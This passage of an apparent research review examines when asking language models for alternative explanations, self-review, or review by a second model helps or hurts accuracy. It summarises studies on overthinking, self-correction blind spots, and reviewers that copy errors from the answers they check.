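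It is easier to show that extra reasoning wastes computation than that it makes judgement or action worse. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) found that models used 5 to 20 times more computation than necessary on simple tasks, mainly by checking too often and exploring too many options, with no gain in accuracy. *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink* (Mia and Amini, 2026) also found that excessive reasoning in agents used more resources without a matching gain in accuracy. But too little reasoning consistently went with wrong or incomplete solutions, so a blanket limit on deliberation is also risky.

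None of these studies used a counter-hypothesis prompt, but they show that deliberation can take the place of evidence, and such a prompt adds deliberation. One precaution is to ask for a single alternative explanation and then require a tool call whose result would differ depending on whether the alternative or the first explanation is correct.

### Critics with the same blind spots

A model that misses an explanation when it answers may also miss it when it lists alternatives. Adding more copies of the model doesn't necessarily help. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate grade-school mathematics problems for two rounds, using nine responses per problem. The debaters got 83.0% right, while a majority vote among nine independent answers got 88.2%.

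An easy remedy is to have the same model review the work in a new conversation. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) describes a "blind spot" in which models fail to fix errors in their own output but fix identical errors when someone else presents them. The blind spot was small or absent in reasoning models. Adding the word "Wait" after the error largely removed it in other models. This raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy without thinking mode from 12% to 87%, about the same as its accuracy with thinking mode.

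*RiddleBench* (2025) reports contrary evidence for one reasoning model, QwQ 32B, which correctly judged flawed reasoning 44.1% of the time when another model had written it and 17.3% when QwQ had written it itself. The comparison isn't quite fair, because QwQ's own errors come from puzzles it couldn't solve, and it may find reasoning about those puzzles harder to judge, whoever wrote it.

Direct evidence for using a new conversation is weak. Song's *Cross-Context Review* (2026) argues for this method. Song's later paper, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), reanalysed the data without a run of doubtful origin. The advantage of a new conversation shrank to 1.5 points on a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of reports that were correct. That difference was not significant.

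The later paper also tested reviewers from other companies on 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that wrote the work, each in a new conversation, found 42.7% of the errors. One such review plus one by a different model found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from the difference between the models. Song also lacks raw output for the original model's reviews.

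A different model may also be better at leaving correct answers alone. In a pilot reported in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems and revised each solution that a reviewer rejected.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 52% |
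| The same model | 85% | 35% | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56% | 2% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 0% | 52% |

The model caught most of its own errors, but it also rejected 18 of its 52 right answers. This did little damage only because it gave the same answer again on 15 of those 18 problems. The three answers it changed all became wrong. Only the improvement with gpt-oss-20b as the reviewer was statistically significant, and the difference between that reviewer and self-review was not. Tanveer also counted unreadable reviews as acceptances. These made up 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews, so it may have appeared to reject fewer right answers than it really does.

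Even a different model is much less independent once it reads the first answer. *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (Zhang and Shrestha, 2026) gives an example in which the question comes down to counting the primes up to 31. Llama 3.1 8B stops its list at 29 and answers 10. Qwen3-8B, working alone, correctly answers 11. When it reviews Llama's solution, it correctly writes that the list should run to 31, but then copies Llama's list, which stops at 29, and answers 10.

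This was the usual pattern across 48 pairs of models and four subjects. When the stronger model could solve a question alone but reviewed a wrong answer from the weaker one, it ended with the right answer only 40% of the time. Reviewers shown their own right answer instead kept it more than 90% of the time, so the second pass itself didn't cause the errors. Of 96 combinations of author and reviewer, only nine beat the stronger model working alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) similarly reports that when critics in debates wrongly endorsed an answer, 85% to 100% of their reviews had accepted its framing instead of checking it.

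Having models answer independently avoids the problem. Zhang and Shrestha had both models answer separately and trained a small program to pick one of the two answers. This was cheaper than having the stronger model review the weaker one, and 4.2 points more accurate. But the program has to learn from questions with known answers. An untrained rule that picked the answer the model had given higher probability did worse than the stronger model alone. An agent investigating a fault could do the equivalent by giving a second model the symptoms and logs but not the first explanation, then running a test for which the two explanations predict different results. Agreement between the explanations is only moderately reassuring. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) notes that models' preference for their own answers does its harm on exactly the questions they get wrong.

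### When each failure is likely

**High initial accuracy** makes an agent more likely to abandon right answers and doubt sound work, because it has more of both to begin with. In *MatSciBench*, self-correction lowered accuracy by 2.6 points on easy questions and 1.1 on hard ones. A prompt that helped an older model can therefore do harm after an upgrade to a more accurate one, even if the new model is no more likely to abandon any given right answer.

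**A lack of outside feedback** contributes to almost all of these failures, since the agent can then rely only on its own arguments. In Stechly and colleagues' colouring task, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 16% to 2% when it criticised its own answers, but rose to 38% when a program that checks solutions correctly gave the criticism instead. They conclude that the content of the criticism matters little, because GPT-4 did about as well when it received no criticism and could try up to 15 times until the program accepted an answer. That holds for colouring, but on the block-stacking task GPT-4 reached 87% when the program pointed out its first mistake and 60% when it learned only that the plan was wrong. Feedback from tools also helped in *MatSciBench*, where running code raised accuracy for four of the five models and self-correction lowered it for four.

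**Asking for many alternatives** gives the model more chances to abandon a right answer. Suppose each alternative has a 3% chance of persuading the model to drop a right answer, independently of the others. The model would then drop 6% of its right answers after two alternatives and 26% after ten. If it started at 80% accuracy, ten alternatives would lose it about 21 percentage points, which is more than the 20 it could gain by correcting every mistake. If the model keeps its first answer, a long list of alternatives can make that answer look better tested. In people, being asked for ten alternatives strengthened hindsight bias.

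**A weak model** may not be able to use the prompt. In Tanveer's pilot, Llama 3.1 8B changed none of the 100 answers but used twice as many tokens. In the number game that Jhaveri and colleagues used, the Dual-Goal prompt lowered success for models without thinking mode. Weak critics can also lower another model's accuracy. When Llama 3.2 3B reviewed Qwen3-8B's code, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on programming tasks fell by 12 points. Smaller models also overthought more in Cuadron's study. But a model with a low starting score can still benefit if it can check its answers. Mistral Large initially solved only 35% of Stav's logic puzzles, then fixed half of its mistakes and reached 65%.
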